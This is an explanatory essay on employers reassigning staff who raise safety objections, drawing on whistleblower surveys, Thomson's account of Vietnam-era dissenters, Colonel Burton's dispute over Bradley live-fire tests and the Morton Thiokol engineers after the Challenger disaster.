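# Reassigning staff who raise safety objections: how it happens and which internal structures prevent it

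## What reassignment does to a safety objection, and how common it is

Employers sometimes respond to an employee's safety warning by moving that person to other work. This has happened in weapons testing, aerospace, nuclear engineering and, more recently, artificial intelligence companies. Unlike dismissal, reassignment leaves the person with a job, often on the same pay. It also means nobody has to say whether the warning was right. Laws against retaliation cover some of these moves, and a few organisations have written rules that require managers to address the warning itself.

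Suppose an engineer at a hospital ventilator company tells her manager that the two-hour alarm test is too short to catch a fault that appears after about ten hours. The manager thanks her. Nine days later he moves her to a team designing a portable model, at the same salary, and a colleague runs the test as planned. The ventilator passes and goes on sale.

What happened to the engineer is a separate question from what happened to her point about the ten hours. She may be quite content working on the portable model, even though the test is still two hours long. The company could instead have lengthened the test and still pushed her out of the team, in which case she would have had grounds for complaint but the patients would not.

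Her claim is an *objection*, meaning a staff member's statement that a decision, product or project is unsafe or wrong. She is the *objector*, whether or not the claim proves correct. A *resolution* is a recorded decision on the merits of an objection, with reasons, by someone with authority to change the outcome. It need not favour the objector. If the head of engineering had signed a note saying that the fault needs a temperature the casing never reaches, her objection would have had a resolution, and anyone could have checked the reasoning. Instead she got a *reassignment*, a change of duties, team, place or access that takes a person away from the matter objected to while keeping them employed. Calling it a reassignment does not accuse anyone of *retaliation*, which is harmful treatment of a person because they raised an objection. The ventilator story as told does not establish that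 she was harmed or that she was moved because she objected.

Her colleagues have watched all this, and if they now keep their own doubts about the ventilator to themselves, their silence is the *chilling effect*. A *dissent procedure*, a formal route for disagreement, would have let her take her objection to someone besides her manager. These procedures vary considerably in strength. A reporting procedure only informs leaders of an objection, while a resolution procedure, such as the one the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has for its own staff, requires them to decide on it.

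### Four routes

The ventilator manager reassigned the engineer without asking her. A reassignment against someone's will is the easiest kind to contest, because an identifiable person ordered it on a specific date.

An offered move feels quite different to the person receiving it. The manager may propose a better post, or the company may have an *opt-out*, which lets staff decline a project on grounds of conscience and work on something else. The objector agrees, perhaps gladly, and nobody has wronged her. Opt-outs suit staff who object to doing the work themselves, but they do much less for those who think nobody should do it, since the project continues with one fewer critic.

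In a *team dispersal*, management closes a safety team and moves its members to other groups. Nobody is singled out, and each member may get a suitable new role. Management may say that safety work belongs inside the product groups, which is a plausible reason. But a team also has a remit, a head who attends certain meetings and a list of unfinished questions, and none of these transfers to the new groups unless someone arranges it.

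Managers can cut an objector off from information without transferring her. She keeps her title and her desk, but they stop inviting her to meetings or sending her test reports. Organisations with secrets to protect practise a legitimate version called *compartmentalisation*, which limits each person's knowledge of a project to what their own task requires. This is useful in weapons work, but it can also prevent objections, because an engineer who never sees the test plan cannot point out that a two-hour test is too short.

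### Why managers move people, and how to read the move

A manager can have practical reasons, without any malice, to transfer an engineer who raises a safety objection rather than dismiss her. Dismissal costs the company notice pay, a replacement and possibly a lawyer, and it leaves a knowledgeable, angry person free to talk. A transfer can be arranged by email, and it keeps her skills in the company while her salary and other interests still give her reasons to be discreet. It is also easy to deny that a transfer was retaliation. An employer usually has to give a reason for a dismissal that somebody can test later, but a staff shortage on another team is generally enough to justify a sideways move on equal pay.

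The ordinary reason given for a reassignment is often true. Engineers change projects all the time, budgets run out, and some people who object also wanted to leave. Even a move that the objection did cause can be defensible. Once someone with authority has considered the objection and rejected it, the work still has to get done, and a person who thinks a test is worthless may not be the right one to run it. Managers are also bad at explaining their decisions. *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), a study by the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears US federal employees' appeals, offers several possible explanations for the retaliation that employees perceived. These include actual reprisal, but also managers communicating their real motives so poorly that staff assumed the worst.

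Mundane evidence such as dates can help distinguish retaliation from ordinary reorganisation, but dates are more useful for ruling retaliation out than for establishing it. A reorganisation plan from March is strong evidence that a manager was not retaliating for an objection made in May. A transfer soon after an objection is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because objections and staffing changes both tend to cluster around deadlines.

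The engineer's new duties can help show why she was moved. It matters whether the portable-ventilator job uses what she knows, whether she still supervises anyone, and whether she can still open the old test files. A manager who simply needed staff elsewhere has little reason to cut off her access to the project she left. The choice of replacement is also evidence, because a company that still took the test seriously would want someone equally able to spot a bad one. Choosing a successor who had already declared the two-hour test adequate suggests a different purpose, as does leaving her old post empty when the work is unfinished.

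It also matters whether the employer ever answered the objection. Failure to answer is weak evidence of motive, since many employers ignore objections from people they never move. But a manager with an honest reason for the transfer can easily give that reason and also get the objection resolved. An employer that moved the objector without recording a decision on her objection has to explain that omission, whatever its motives were. None of this evidence settles a case alone, and courts apply their own tests.

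### Exit, voice and domestication

In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two active responses to discontent with an organisation. Members can stay and complain in the hope of improving matters, which he called voice, or they can leave, which he called exit. His earlier book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), examined how the two affect each other. The prospect of exit can make managers listen, but actual exit can also deprive an organisation of its best complainers, because the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave.

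Reassignment fits neither category well. The ventilator engineer has exited the team running the test, but she is still on the company's payroll. There is no vacancy or resignation letter for the board to ask about, and her move does not appear in the staff turnover figures. She can still complain, but her voice is weaker because she no longer sees the test and the people she complains to can reply that it is not her project.

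James Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, described a stranger outcome than reassignment, in which the dissenter keeps his post. Thomson had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966, and his essay in *The Atlantic* asked what had become of the officials who doubted the war. He answered that many had been in government all along, and that their colleagues had made them comfortable, a process he called "the domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts, the administration encouraged him to serve as its in-house devil's advocate and asked for his views at intervals as the war escalated. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for righteousness. The others felt they had given the dovish option a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Thomson counts himself among the domesticated,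 since his boss at the White House called him his "favorite dove" and he admits he rather liked it.

Ball had, in effect, a procedure for raising objections and a place in the discussions. In Thomson's account, others heard him out instead of answering him. Keeping an objector in post therefore doesn't prove that an organisation has dealt with the objection, and a rule protecting objectors from transfer would not have helped Ball get an answer.

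The essay also describes treatment much closer to reassignment. As Vietnam became a more sensitive issue and moved up the bureaucracy, senior generalists took over from the specialists, and in a crisis officials considered briefing papers too sensitive even for specialists to review. Loyal "can-do guys" replaced increasingly pessimistic experts. Some doubters ended up doing public relations because their own doubts made them good at soothing other doubters. While others made the policy, one senior colleague who had worked on Indochina for about a decade spent most of his working time drafting replies to prominent critics and receiving delegations of Quakers and clergymen.

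Thomson also gives an early account of a chilling effect. Career diplomats reported less candidly from Saigon because they remembered how Senate committees had pilloried colleagues who reported frankly from China during the Second World War. Among senior people he saw a subtler pressure, the "effectiveness" trap, where an official stays quiet on one issue to keep some influence over the next. The trap helps explain why offering a move can work so well on people who are not cowards, since they can tell themselves, sometimes correctly, that they will do more good in the new post.

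This is the recollection of one participant who had come to see the policy as a calamity, and it cannot show that a better hearing for Ball would have changed anything. Thomson concedes that things might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. The account is useful for the mechanisms it describes, which others can look for in other records.

### What the studies count

There are few good figures on staff who are reassigned after raising safety objections. Most research is about *whistleblowers*, who report wrongdoing to people inside or outside their organisation, and much of what they report is fraud or waste.

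*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is the study closest to AI policy. Beri and Baker chose 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project and one on Wikipedia. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic sources. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers faced retaliation; the lower figure counts only the 17 clear cases, and the upper figure also counts every unclear one. Harassment (27 to 37 per cent) and unjust termination (20 to 30 per cent) were the most common forms, so transfers were less common than either. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and made little or no difference to the careers of 23 to 40 per cent.

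An older study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in December 2010), examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with at least $750 million in assets. The sample came from 2,171 securities class actions filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004, and excluded suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for under $3 million and several other doubtful categories. The study used roughly 800 news items per case to identify who first brought the alleged fraud to light. Employees did so in 17 per cent of cases. Of the employees whose names were public, 82 per cent alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had had their responsibilities significantly changed.

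Dyck and colleagues recorded termination, quitting and reduced responsibility in a single yes-or-no column, so the 82 per cent cannot show how many whistleblowers lost their jobs and how many lost only their duties, though people often quote it as a dismissal rate. A draft from September 2009 lists 27 employee whistleblowers, 37 per cent of them anonymous, so the percentage describes about 14 people out of 17. Wrongful-dismissal suits accompanied 29 per cent of the identified cases, and the economists could not tell whether the firm had fired the person for an internal warning or the person had gone public in revenge for being fired. Anyone who tries to infer motive from timing has the same difficulty.

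The best figures on reassignment alone come from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which surveyed random samples of US federal employees in 1992 (13,432 replies) and 2010 (more than 40,000). People who said they had experienced reprisal, or a threat of it, in the previous 12 months for reporting an activity could tick every form it took. The rows below show the percentage of that group who ticked each kind of move, with dismissal for comparison.

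| Form of reprisal | Threatened, 1992 | Experienced, 1992 | Threatened, 2010 | Experienced, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less desirable or less important duties | 8.0 | 36.1 | 9.3 | 45.9 |
| Transfer or reassignment to a different job with less desirable duties | 3.8 | 22.9 | 6.1 | 29.1 |
| Reassignment to a different geographical location | 3.1 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 13.7 |
| Dismissal | 1.9 | 0.7 | 9.1 | 8.9 |

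In 2010, 36 per cent of the employees whom others had identified as the source of a report perceived reprisal or threats, and about three in ten of that group said that managers had moved them to a worse job. Together, these shares suggest that roughly one in ten identified reporters had been moved this way within a year. The same calculation for 1992 gives about one in twelve.

These numbers are rough. The 2010 percentages are based on about 400 people, with a margin of error of five points either way, and they record what employees believed about their managers' reasons. The figure for dismissal is certainly too low, since people who have been fired are normally not included in a survey of current staff. Also, only 4.6 per cent of those who had observed wrongdoing in 2010 said that the most serious instance was a danger to public health or safety, while 39 per cent said it was a badly managed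 programme.

In the table, nearly five times as many people had been transferred in 2010 as had been threatened with a transfer, whereas threats of dismissal and actual dismissals were about level. The dismissed staff missing from the data distort this comparison, but the pattern fits the account of why managers like transfers, because a manager who wants a move to pass as routine is unlikely to announce it beforehand as a punishment.

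*Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (Merit Systems Protection Board, 1993) reports 1992 survey answers from employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity and had not reported it. Their most common reason, cited by 59 per cent, was a belief that nothing would be done. Fear of reprisal came second, at 33 per cent. It is a guess that the same holds for safety objections. If so, the unchanged two-hour test may discourage the ventilator engineer's colleagues from objecting as much as her transfer does, and protecting her from transfer would address their fear of reprisal but not the more common reason for silence.

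### Which cases come to light

The rate of retaliation is lower in samples of less famous cases. It is 82 per cent among named whistleblowers in large corporate frauds (counting altered duties as retaliation), 57 to 67 per cent in Beri and Baker's lists of notable cases, and 36 per cent among identified reporters in the federal workforce. The 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, as the CFA Institute summarised it, found a rate of 22 per cent among US workers who had reported wrongdoing. The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but selection would produce this order, because journalists have little reason to write about a person whose manager listened and fixed the problem.

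Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, contains only whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, and leans towards well-known cases. The same selection problem affects collections of AI cases. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, identified more than 70 cases involving AI safety or major technology firms and had published 22 of them by March 2026. All six cases with named individuals had some effect on the company and attracted public support. Objections inside companies surely do not succeed at that rate. AIWI also did not contact the companies for their side.

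Famous cases exaggerate how often objectors suffer, but they also obscure the mildest outcome, reassignment. Employees who believe they have suffered reprisal seldom complain to the bodies whose files researchers read. In 2010, by the Merit Systems Protection Board's count, 9 per cent of them complained to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that investigates such claims, and 4 per cent filed an action with the Board. About a quarter did nothing, down from 45 per cent in 1992. Someone reassigned to a tolerable job on full pay has less reason to complain than most of these employees, and more to lose by complaining.

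Surveys of whole workforces avoid the bias towards famous cases, but they count a reassignment only if the person regards it as a reprisal. Someone who accepted an offered move would probably not report it, and members of a dispersed team might not either. An objector who stopped receiving the test reports may not know that anything had changed. Perceptions also change from year to year. The Whistleblowers Blog reports that the share of federal employees who believed they had seen or experienced any prohibited personnel practice, a legal category that includes reprisal for whistleblowing, rose from 34 per cent in 2010 to 46 per cent in 2016. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* shows that it had fallen to 29 per cent by 2021. The one-in-ten estimate is therefore probably too low as a count of people moved after objecting, and it could be wrong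 in either direction as a count of people whose managers moved them to punish them.

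## James Burton and the Bradley armoured vehicle tests, 1984 to 1986

Researchers can trace what became of the objections raised by Colonel James Burton of the US Air Force because, after he retired, Congress and its auditors continued to examine the tests he had criticised. Surveys can count employees who lost their posts after objecting, but they cannot show what became of each objection.

The Air Force had lent Burton to the research and engineering office of the Secretary of Defense, where he managed Joint Live Fire, a programme begun in 1984 to fire Soviet munitions at American vehicles and aircraft loaded for combat. One of the first vehicles on its list was the Army's Bradley, which carries infantry into battle alongside tanks and has a 25-millimetre gun and anti-tank missiles. In *Army Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance*,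 Gebicke (1987) testified for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, that the basic vehicle's armour could withstand munitions of up to 14.5 millimetres. Anything that got through and hit the stored shells or missiles could destroy the vehicle and kill everyone in it, up to nine soldiers in the infantry version and five in the cavalry version.

### What Burton objected to

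The armour testers expected to judge survivability mainly with computer models. Those models were based largely on trials held in Canada in the late 1950s, according to GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987), and American testers had seldom fired at armoured vehicles since. Under the first plan for Joint Live Fire, most of the armoured targets would have carried no fuel, ammunition or hydraulic fluid. The testers would have measured how warheads penetrated the armour and used the models to estimate the rest. The Secretary's office, where Burton worked, rejected that plan in 1984 because it left out the major causes of an armoured vehicle's vulnerability, so his objection was at first the office's official position.

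The Army then took the Bradley out of the programme, with that office's agreement. It argued that it could test the vehicle sooner, on a larger scale and with its own Bradleys. The Secretary's office kept oversight, so Burton monitored the Army's tests.

In the first phase, in 1985, the Army fired ten shots at fully loaded vehicles, all aimed to miss the ammunition. It used the cavalry version, so each hit endangered fewer people than it would have in the infantry version. Testers chose the points of impact beforehand, and Burton told Congress that they used rail-guided weapons to hit them. Stars and Stripes (1986) reported that he thought such tests were acceptable but not sufficient, and that he wanted the Army to fire under simulated combat conditions as well.

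Much of the dispute was about what the tests were for. The Army's Ballistics Research Laboratory wanted measurements to check its models, and a shot into stored ammunition would add little useful data and wreck a scarce vehicle. Burton wanted to find out what killed crews so that designers could change it, which made hits on the ammunition especially important to test.

GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (February 1986) compared Burton's evaluation with the Pentagon's report to Congress. Burton had reported that most anti-armour weapons did considerable damage, that the stored ammunition was a major hazard and that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. The auditors agreed that the tests did not give a realistic picture of the vehicle's vulnerability or likely casualties, and that the test conditions had made it look less vulnerable. But they did not think live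 firing was enough by itself and also wanted data from the Army's models.

### The Army's reply

General Maxwell Thurman, the Army's Vice Chief of Staff, answered the criticism at a House subcommittee hearing on 28 January 1986, where Burton also testified. According to an account of the hearing reposted on a blog, *regarding bradley fighting vehicle* (2023), Thurman said that the Secretary's office had helped design the test plan and had approved it, and that both that office and GAO had observed the firing. He said the Army already knew that certain hits would be catastrophic and saw no need to test for them. He also argued that random shots could not produce predictable, usable data.

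He also argued that a Bradley survives by moving fast, using the terrain and killing the enemy first, with armour as only one part of its protection. Other Army officials told Stars and Stripes that it was never meant to stop anti-tank rounds.

These points are reasonable, but they mostly answer a different question. GAO set out the chance of losing a vehicle as a product of three probabilities, with invented numbers as an illustration:

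P(kill) = P(engagement) × P(hit, given engagement) × P(kill, given a hit) = 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14

Speed and cover reduce the first two terms. Live-fire tests measure only the last term. Designers can reduce that term by moving the ammunition, regardless of how well the crew drives.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a casualty. After shot 38 the Pentagon's analyst counted five and the Army three, partly because the Army did not count a ruptured eardrum. Thurman pointed out that the general sitting beside him had ruptured an eardrum in Vietnam and gone on to win the Distinguished Service Cross. GAO later cited a paper from the Army's own laboratory, according to which a ruptured eardrum could leave a soldier unable to perform certain tasks, but it found too little evidence in the literature to settle the question.

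### Alaska, Ohio or retirement

Burton's memos criticising the Bradley became public in autumn 1984. Reports followed in November that a budget cut would eliminate his job (Black, 1986, *Transfer or retire, AF tells critic of Bradley*). Members of Congress complained, and he stayed. In March 1985 the Air Force confirmed that it had ordered him to Elmendorf Air Force Base in Alaska as a deputy chief of staff. Two senators and two representatives wrote to Pentagon officials to support him and demand more realistic tests of the Bradley. Air Force Secretary Verne Orr let him remain, and the Army began its live-fire tests.

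On 3 April 1986, during the second phase of testing, the Air Force told Burton to retire or become deputy director of mission area analysis at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. His supporters in Congress asked that he stay at least until the tests ended. Officials extended his deadline by a few days but expected the order to stand, and he retired that year.

The Air Force gave no public explanation. Unnamed officers told Black that the order had nothing to do with Burton's criticism. They said he had avoided normal rotations and stayed in Washington since 1969, which was unfair to everyone else. Seventeen years in Washington was a good reason to move him at some point, but a weaker reason to do it in April 1986, when the Army expected to finish the tests early that summer. GAO's critical report had become public nine days before the ultimatum, though the timing alone does little to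 prove that the two were connected.

The Pentagon's inspector general cleared the Air Force of any impropriety. Senator David Pryor and Representative Mel Levine, who had conducted their own inquiry, alleged that the Air Force had forced Burton out for his criticism. They called the inspector general's report "incomplete and misleading", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), and asked for a congressional investigation.

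The choice of successor also does not suggest that anyone wanted to bury the objection. The new programme manager told GAO that crew survivability was his principal concern, and he asked the testers to pay more attention to it. *The Bradley vehicle's troubles*, a Christian Science Monitor editorial from the time, raised a different worry, that transferring knowledgeable critics sends a message to other officers whether or not the Pentagon intends it. This is the chilling effect, though nobody seems to have measured whether other test officers raised fewer objections afterwards.

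### The tests after Burton

One of Burton's last disputes with the Army was about where to aim the test shots. For the second phase, the Army proposed to draw an ellipse around the centre of the vehicle's visible shape and let the test director pick points inside it. Army analysts said the ellipse would contain 68 per cent of the hits from gunners aiming at the centre. Burton replied that this was a statistical mistake. In a normal distribution, 68 per cent of results fall within one standard deviation of the average when they vary in only one direction, such as sideways. Shots also vary vertically, and an ellipse reaching one standard deviation in each direction holds only 39 per cent of them. In combat data on hits from the RPG-7, a Soviet-designed rocket launcher, the figure was 29 per cent. GAO found no evidence that the Army had meant to bias the sample, but thought the method probably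 would bias it.

The Army's Chief of Staff suspended all Bradley testing in April 1986, the month of the ultimatum. It resumed in October, after Burton had retired. Meanwhile, the Pentagon and the Army had asked a committee of the National Research Council, an independent scientific body, for a better way to choose shots. The committee proposed picking the angle of attack and the point of impact at random, as Burton's side wanted, provided that the shot's path crossed the crew compartment. Testers could score a plainly catastrophic hit as a kill without firing it, which met Thurman's side's objection to testing the obvious. The Army adopted this method. The new plan also covered the infantry version, and it was the only detailed plan GAO saw that explicitly aimed to estimate casualties.

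This came close to resolving Burton's objection, and Congress went further by changing the law. In August 1986 the House had rejected, by 277 votes to 123, a proposal to stop buying Bradleys until the Pentagon had completed live-fire tests and reported the results, as Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 732* (1986) records. But the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1987 required both live-fire and operational tests of the vehicle. It also barred new weapon systems of the kinds it covered from going beyond low-rate initial production until they had undergone realistic survivability tests. The targets had to be "configured for combat", which the act defined as carrying all the flammable and explosive materials normally on board. The Secretary of Defense could waive the tests only by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

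By December 1987 the Army had decided to modify the roughly 3,200 Bradleys still to be built and to refit many older ones. Gebicke listed the changes:

- reactive armour, which explodes outward to weaken an incoming warhead
- extra steel plate
- a liner to catch fragments inside the crew compartment
- ammunition moved to less vulnerable places inside the vehicle

The changes would raise the Bradley's weight from about 50,000 to 65,000 pounds and add $1.6 billion to its lifetime cost. The Secretary's office had also encouraged a layout that stored the fuel and missiles outside the vehicle to minimise casualties. The Army tested a version with this layout but kept the fuel and missiles inside.

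GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) warned that in the new tests the Army would fire too few rounds from some likely enemy weapons for the results to be statistically significant. The law also did not require the Army to act on live-fire results for other vehicles already in service.

### Criticism of Burton's version

Most people who know this story know it from *The Pentagon Wars*, a 1998 HBO comedy, but the film is unreliable. It shows the Bradley still stuck in development when Burton arrives, although the vehicle was already in service by then. By early 1986, one division in Germany had 370 of them. In a well-known sequence, generals spoil a simple troop carrier by adding a turret and missiles, but since the 1960s the Army had wanted a vehicle that infantry could fight from. The film is also based on Burton's own memoir, so it is not independent support for his account.

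The official inquiries offer better criticism. GAO noted that earlier investigations, including the House Armed Services Committee's *HASC Staff Inquiry into the Bradley Live Fire Test Program* (1986), did not conclude that the Army had chosen its shots to make the Bradley look safer. GAO itself thought that critics had somewhat overstated the failures of the vulnerability models, and that purely random shots used expensive targets inefficiently.

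Burton was also hard to work with, at least for the people he distrusted. The manager of the armour tests complained to GAO of being "dictated to almost daily". Officials on the aircraft side said that Burton had wanted to skip component tests and fire at complete aircraft from the start, until they persuaded him that this would destroy aircraft and teach little. The armour testers made essentially the same argument but did not persuade him. Burton admitted to treating them more harshly, saying that their plan relied on models and neglected fire and explosions. He was right about the main defect in the tests, but he could still have been wrong about the Army's motives.

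### Why the objection outlasted the objector

In an earlier Air Force case, A. Ernest Fitzgerald, a civilian cost analyst, told a congressional committee in November 1968 that the C-5A transport aircraft could run about $2 billion over budget. By Fitzgerald's account, the Air Force then took him off major weapons and gave him trivial work, such as reviewing the costs of a bowling alley in Thailand. It abolished his job in January 1970, citing cost savings. The Civil Service Commission ruled in 1973 that the Air Force had dismissed him improperly, for personal reasons, but did not accept that his testimony was the motive. He got his old position back only through a settlement in 1982.

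Fitzgerald gave Congress his warning, a number, when he testified, so taking away his duties could prevent further warnings but could not withdraw that one. Burton's objection was easier to suppress because he was saying that nobody had run the right test, and someone still had to supply loaded vehicles, fire at them and let outsiders see the results.

Congress could insist on that because it was outside Burton's chain of command and controlled the money. It failed to keep him in his post in 1986, but its interest in the tests did not depend on his presence. GAO's second *Bradley Vehicle* report (1986), published that November, recommended operational tests timed so that Congress would have the results before deciding on the next year's purchases, and the Pentagon carried them out.

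If Congress had not intervened, Burton would probably have lost his job in late 1984 or gone to Alaska the following spring, before the Army began its live-fire tests of the Bradley. Some live firing might have happened anyway, since the Secretary's office had already rejected a plan built around empty vehicles. But the same office had let the Army take the Bradley back and, by Thurman's account, had approved the tests that Burton criticised. With Burton gone, GAO would have had no dissenting evaluation to compare with the Pentagon's report. A more accommodating manager might have got the armour tests done sooner, as happened with the aircraft tests, but they would probably have been the kind Burton objected to.

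Burton's protection also depended on publicity. Members of Congress took up his case after his memos became public. Congress also helped restore the Challenger engineers to their work in 1986, but most objectors never attract that kind of attention.

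## Morton Thiokol's engineers after the Challenger disaster, 1986

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986, its managers overruled engineers who objected to launching the Challenger the next morning, but did not reassign anyone. The crew died in the launch. The reassignments came weeks later, after two of the objectors had told investigators about that evening.

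Each booster was a stack of four segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. At ignition, pressure inside the rocket bent the joint, and a gap began to open within a fraction of a second. The primary ring had to seal the gap before it opened too far, or hot gas would blow past. The secondary ring was a backup, but the same bending could lift it off the metal. Cold made the rubber harder and slower to spring back. Roger Boisjoly, one of the company's seal experts, compared relying on a cold ring to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. In a bench test at 50°F (10°C), a ring lost contact with the metal when the gap opened fully and had not regained it ten minutes later.

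### The teleconference

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. That afternoon, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah had learned that Florida would be far colder than at any previous launch, with a forecast of about 26°F (−3°C) for launch time. Robert Ebeling, one of their managers, phoned Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project and was Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site. McDonald asked for a recommendation from Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, and said that this should be an engineering decision, not a programme management one.

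The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked the plant, the launch site and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. The engineers' main evidence was a launch in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Afterwards Boisjoly had found jet-black grease between the rings in two joints, a sign that hot gas had passed the primary ring. Lund recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programmes, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

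NASA's managers objected that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain it. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had much more soot, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch over the contractor's objection. At some point Mulloy said something close to "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He later complained that people quoted this out of context. He said the shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch.

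Kilminster asked for five minutes off the call, and the break lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, a structures supervisor, kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs from the earlier flights. Each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". He polled four managers (himself, Lund, Kilminster and Cal Wiggins, who ran the space division), and they agreed to launch.

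The four managers, who all had engineering backgrounds, had technical arguments for launching. Tests had shown that an O-ring could lose 125 thousandths of an inch to erosion and still seal, and the worst erosion on the previous cold flight was 38 thousandths. A test rig had also held pressure at 30°F, although Boisjoly later pointed out that the rig did not move as the real joint did and was not built to test whether a joint would seal. The managers told their superiors afterwards that they had not felt pressure from NASA.

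Mason had changed who made the recommendation. Lund had presented the engineers' conclusion before the break, but the recommendation after it came from a poll of four managers, including Lund. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer below management level spoke in favour of launching, and nobody asked for his view of the final version. He didn't dispute that managers may overrule an engineer after hearing him out.

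Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a rocket was ready to fly, but that evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which the engineers could not do.

Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m., and at Hardy's request he signed it and faxed it to NASA. McDonald told Mulloy that he wouldn't sign it and that the approval would have to come from the plant. Popular accounts describe this as a refusal, but McDonald testified that Mulloy had never asked him to sign. NASA's managers remembered him as less opposed to launching than he later sounded. Before the break he had urged his colleagues to consider the position of the backup ring, and Hardy took this as support for launching. McDonald said he meant that Thiokol would have to analyse both rings before it could justify any limit below 53°F.

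Kilminster's fax looks a lot like a resolution, because it gave reasons and Thiokol could have stopped the launch, but it was a bad one. McDonald told a House committee in June that about five of the fax's nine points were reasons not to launch. NASA's top launch officials never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to tell them. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but he did not mention the O-rings.

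On the drive to work the next morning, Ebeling told his daughter to expect a catastrophe, as she recalled in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission traced the accident to the seals in the lowest joint between segments of the right booster.

### New duties for two witnesses

McDonald told the Rogers Commission about Thiokol's first recommendation in a closed session that February. When the commission asked about his current job at its last hearing, on 2 May, he said he had lost the motor project after testifying in Florida on 14 February and was now responsible for scheduling. Wiggins, one of the four managers who had approved the launch, told him about the change without giving a reason. McDonald's staff went to a man who used to work for him, and for a while McDonald reported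 to that man too. Years later, he told The Commercial Dispatch that he had even lost his secretary and thought the company wanted him to quit.

Thiokol then brought Ed Dorsey out of retirement to run the division, and Dorsey made McDonald director of special projects. This job was closer to the real work, as McDonald could review data on the failure, help define a full-scale test and suggest improvements. But he did not get his staff back, and management would not let him return to Marshall, where he had been working on the failure investigation. Colleagues took one of his proposed repairs to the first formal meeting there without inviting him, and he had to borrow a copy of the presentation.

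Boisjoly kept working on the seals, with the new title of seal coordinator, but he told the commissioners that the company had sidelined him in its dealings with NASA. He made more specific allegations in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, an account he wrote while on disability pay. He wrote that colleagues sometimes changed his design information without telling him and that someone else presented it to NASA. He also alleged that Ed Garrison, president of the aerospace group, had ordered his isolation and had rebuked him the night before the May hearing for airing the company's dirty laundry.

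Thompson kept his assignment even though he had opposed the launch as forcefully as Boisjoly and had also testified, so Thiokol was not simply removing everyone who had objected. McDonald and Boisjoly may have stood out because of what they did after the accident. McDonald criticised NASA bluntly, and Boisjoly gave his memos to a commissioner and contradicted Mason's testimony.

Some of the other changes had ordinary explanations. Ebeling lost his seal task force to another manager. This upset him until Dorsey pointed out that Ebeling had too much to do and that the other manager's programme had stopped. Kilminster's duties had also changed.

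### The Commission, Congress and the company's explanation

Rogers asked McDonald whether the company had in effect punished him for being right, and McDonald said he felt it had. Kilminster replied that he knew of no demotion. McDonald partly agreed, saying the company "just took my people away and gave me a more menial job". Rogers said the company should have promoted both men, and he asked Kilminster to tell management how shocking he found their treatment.

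Rogers also told the witnesses that they could bring information straight to the Commission. Mulloy had come to McDonald's office in March. McDonald said that Mulloy slammed the door and demanded to know why McDonald was bypassing his own management and NASA. Mulloy remembered shaking hands and asking why McDonald had not told his managers before the launch that he still objected.

The Commission released the transcript, and Congress reacted within days. According to the Congressional Record Index, Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution on 14 May that would have barred Morton Thiokol from NASA contracts until the head of GAO, whose auditors had examined the Bradley tests, determined how the company had treated its witnesses. McDonald remembered a congressman telling him that the resolution had passed, but the index's entry for *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986) lists only its introduction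 and remarks in the House. Thiokol depended on NASA for its booster business and soon announced that it was restoring both men, which Boisjoly credited to some very angry senators.

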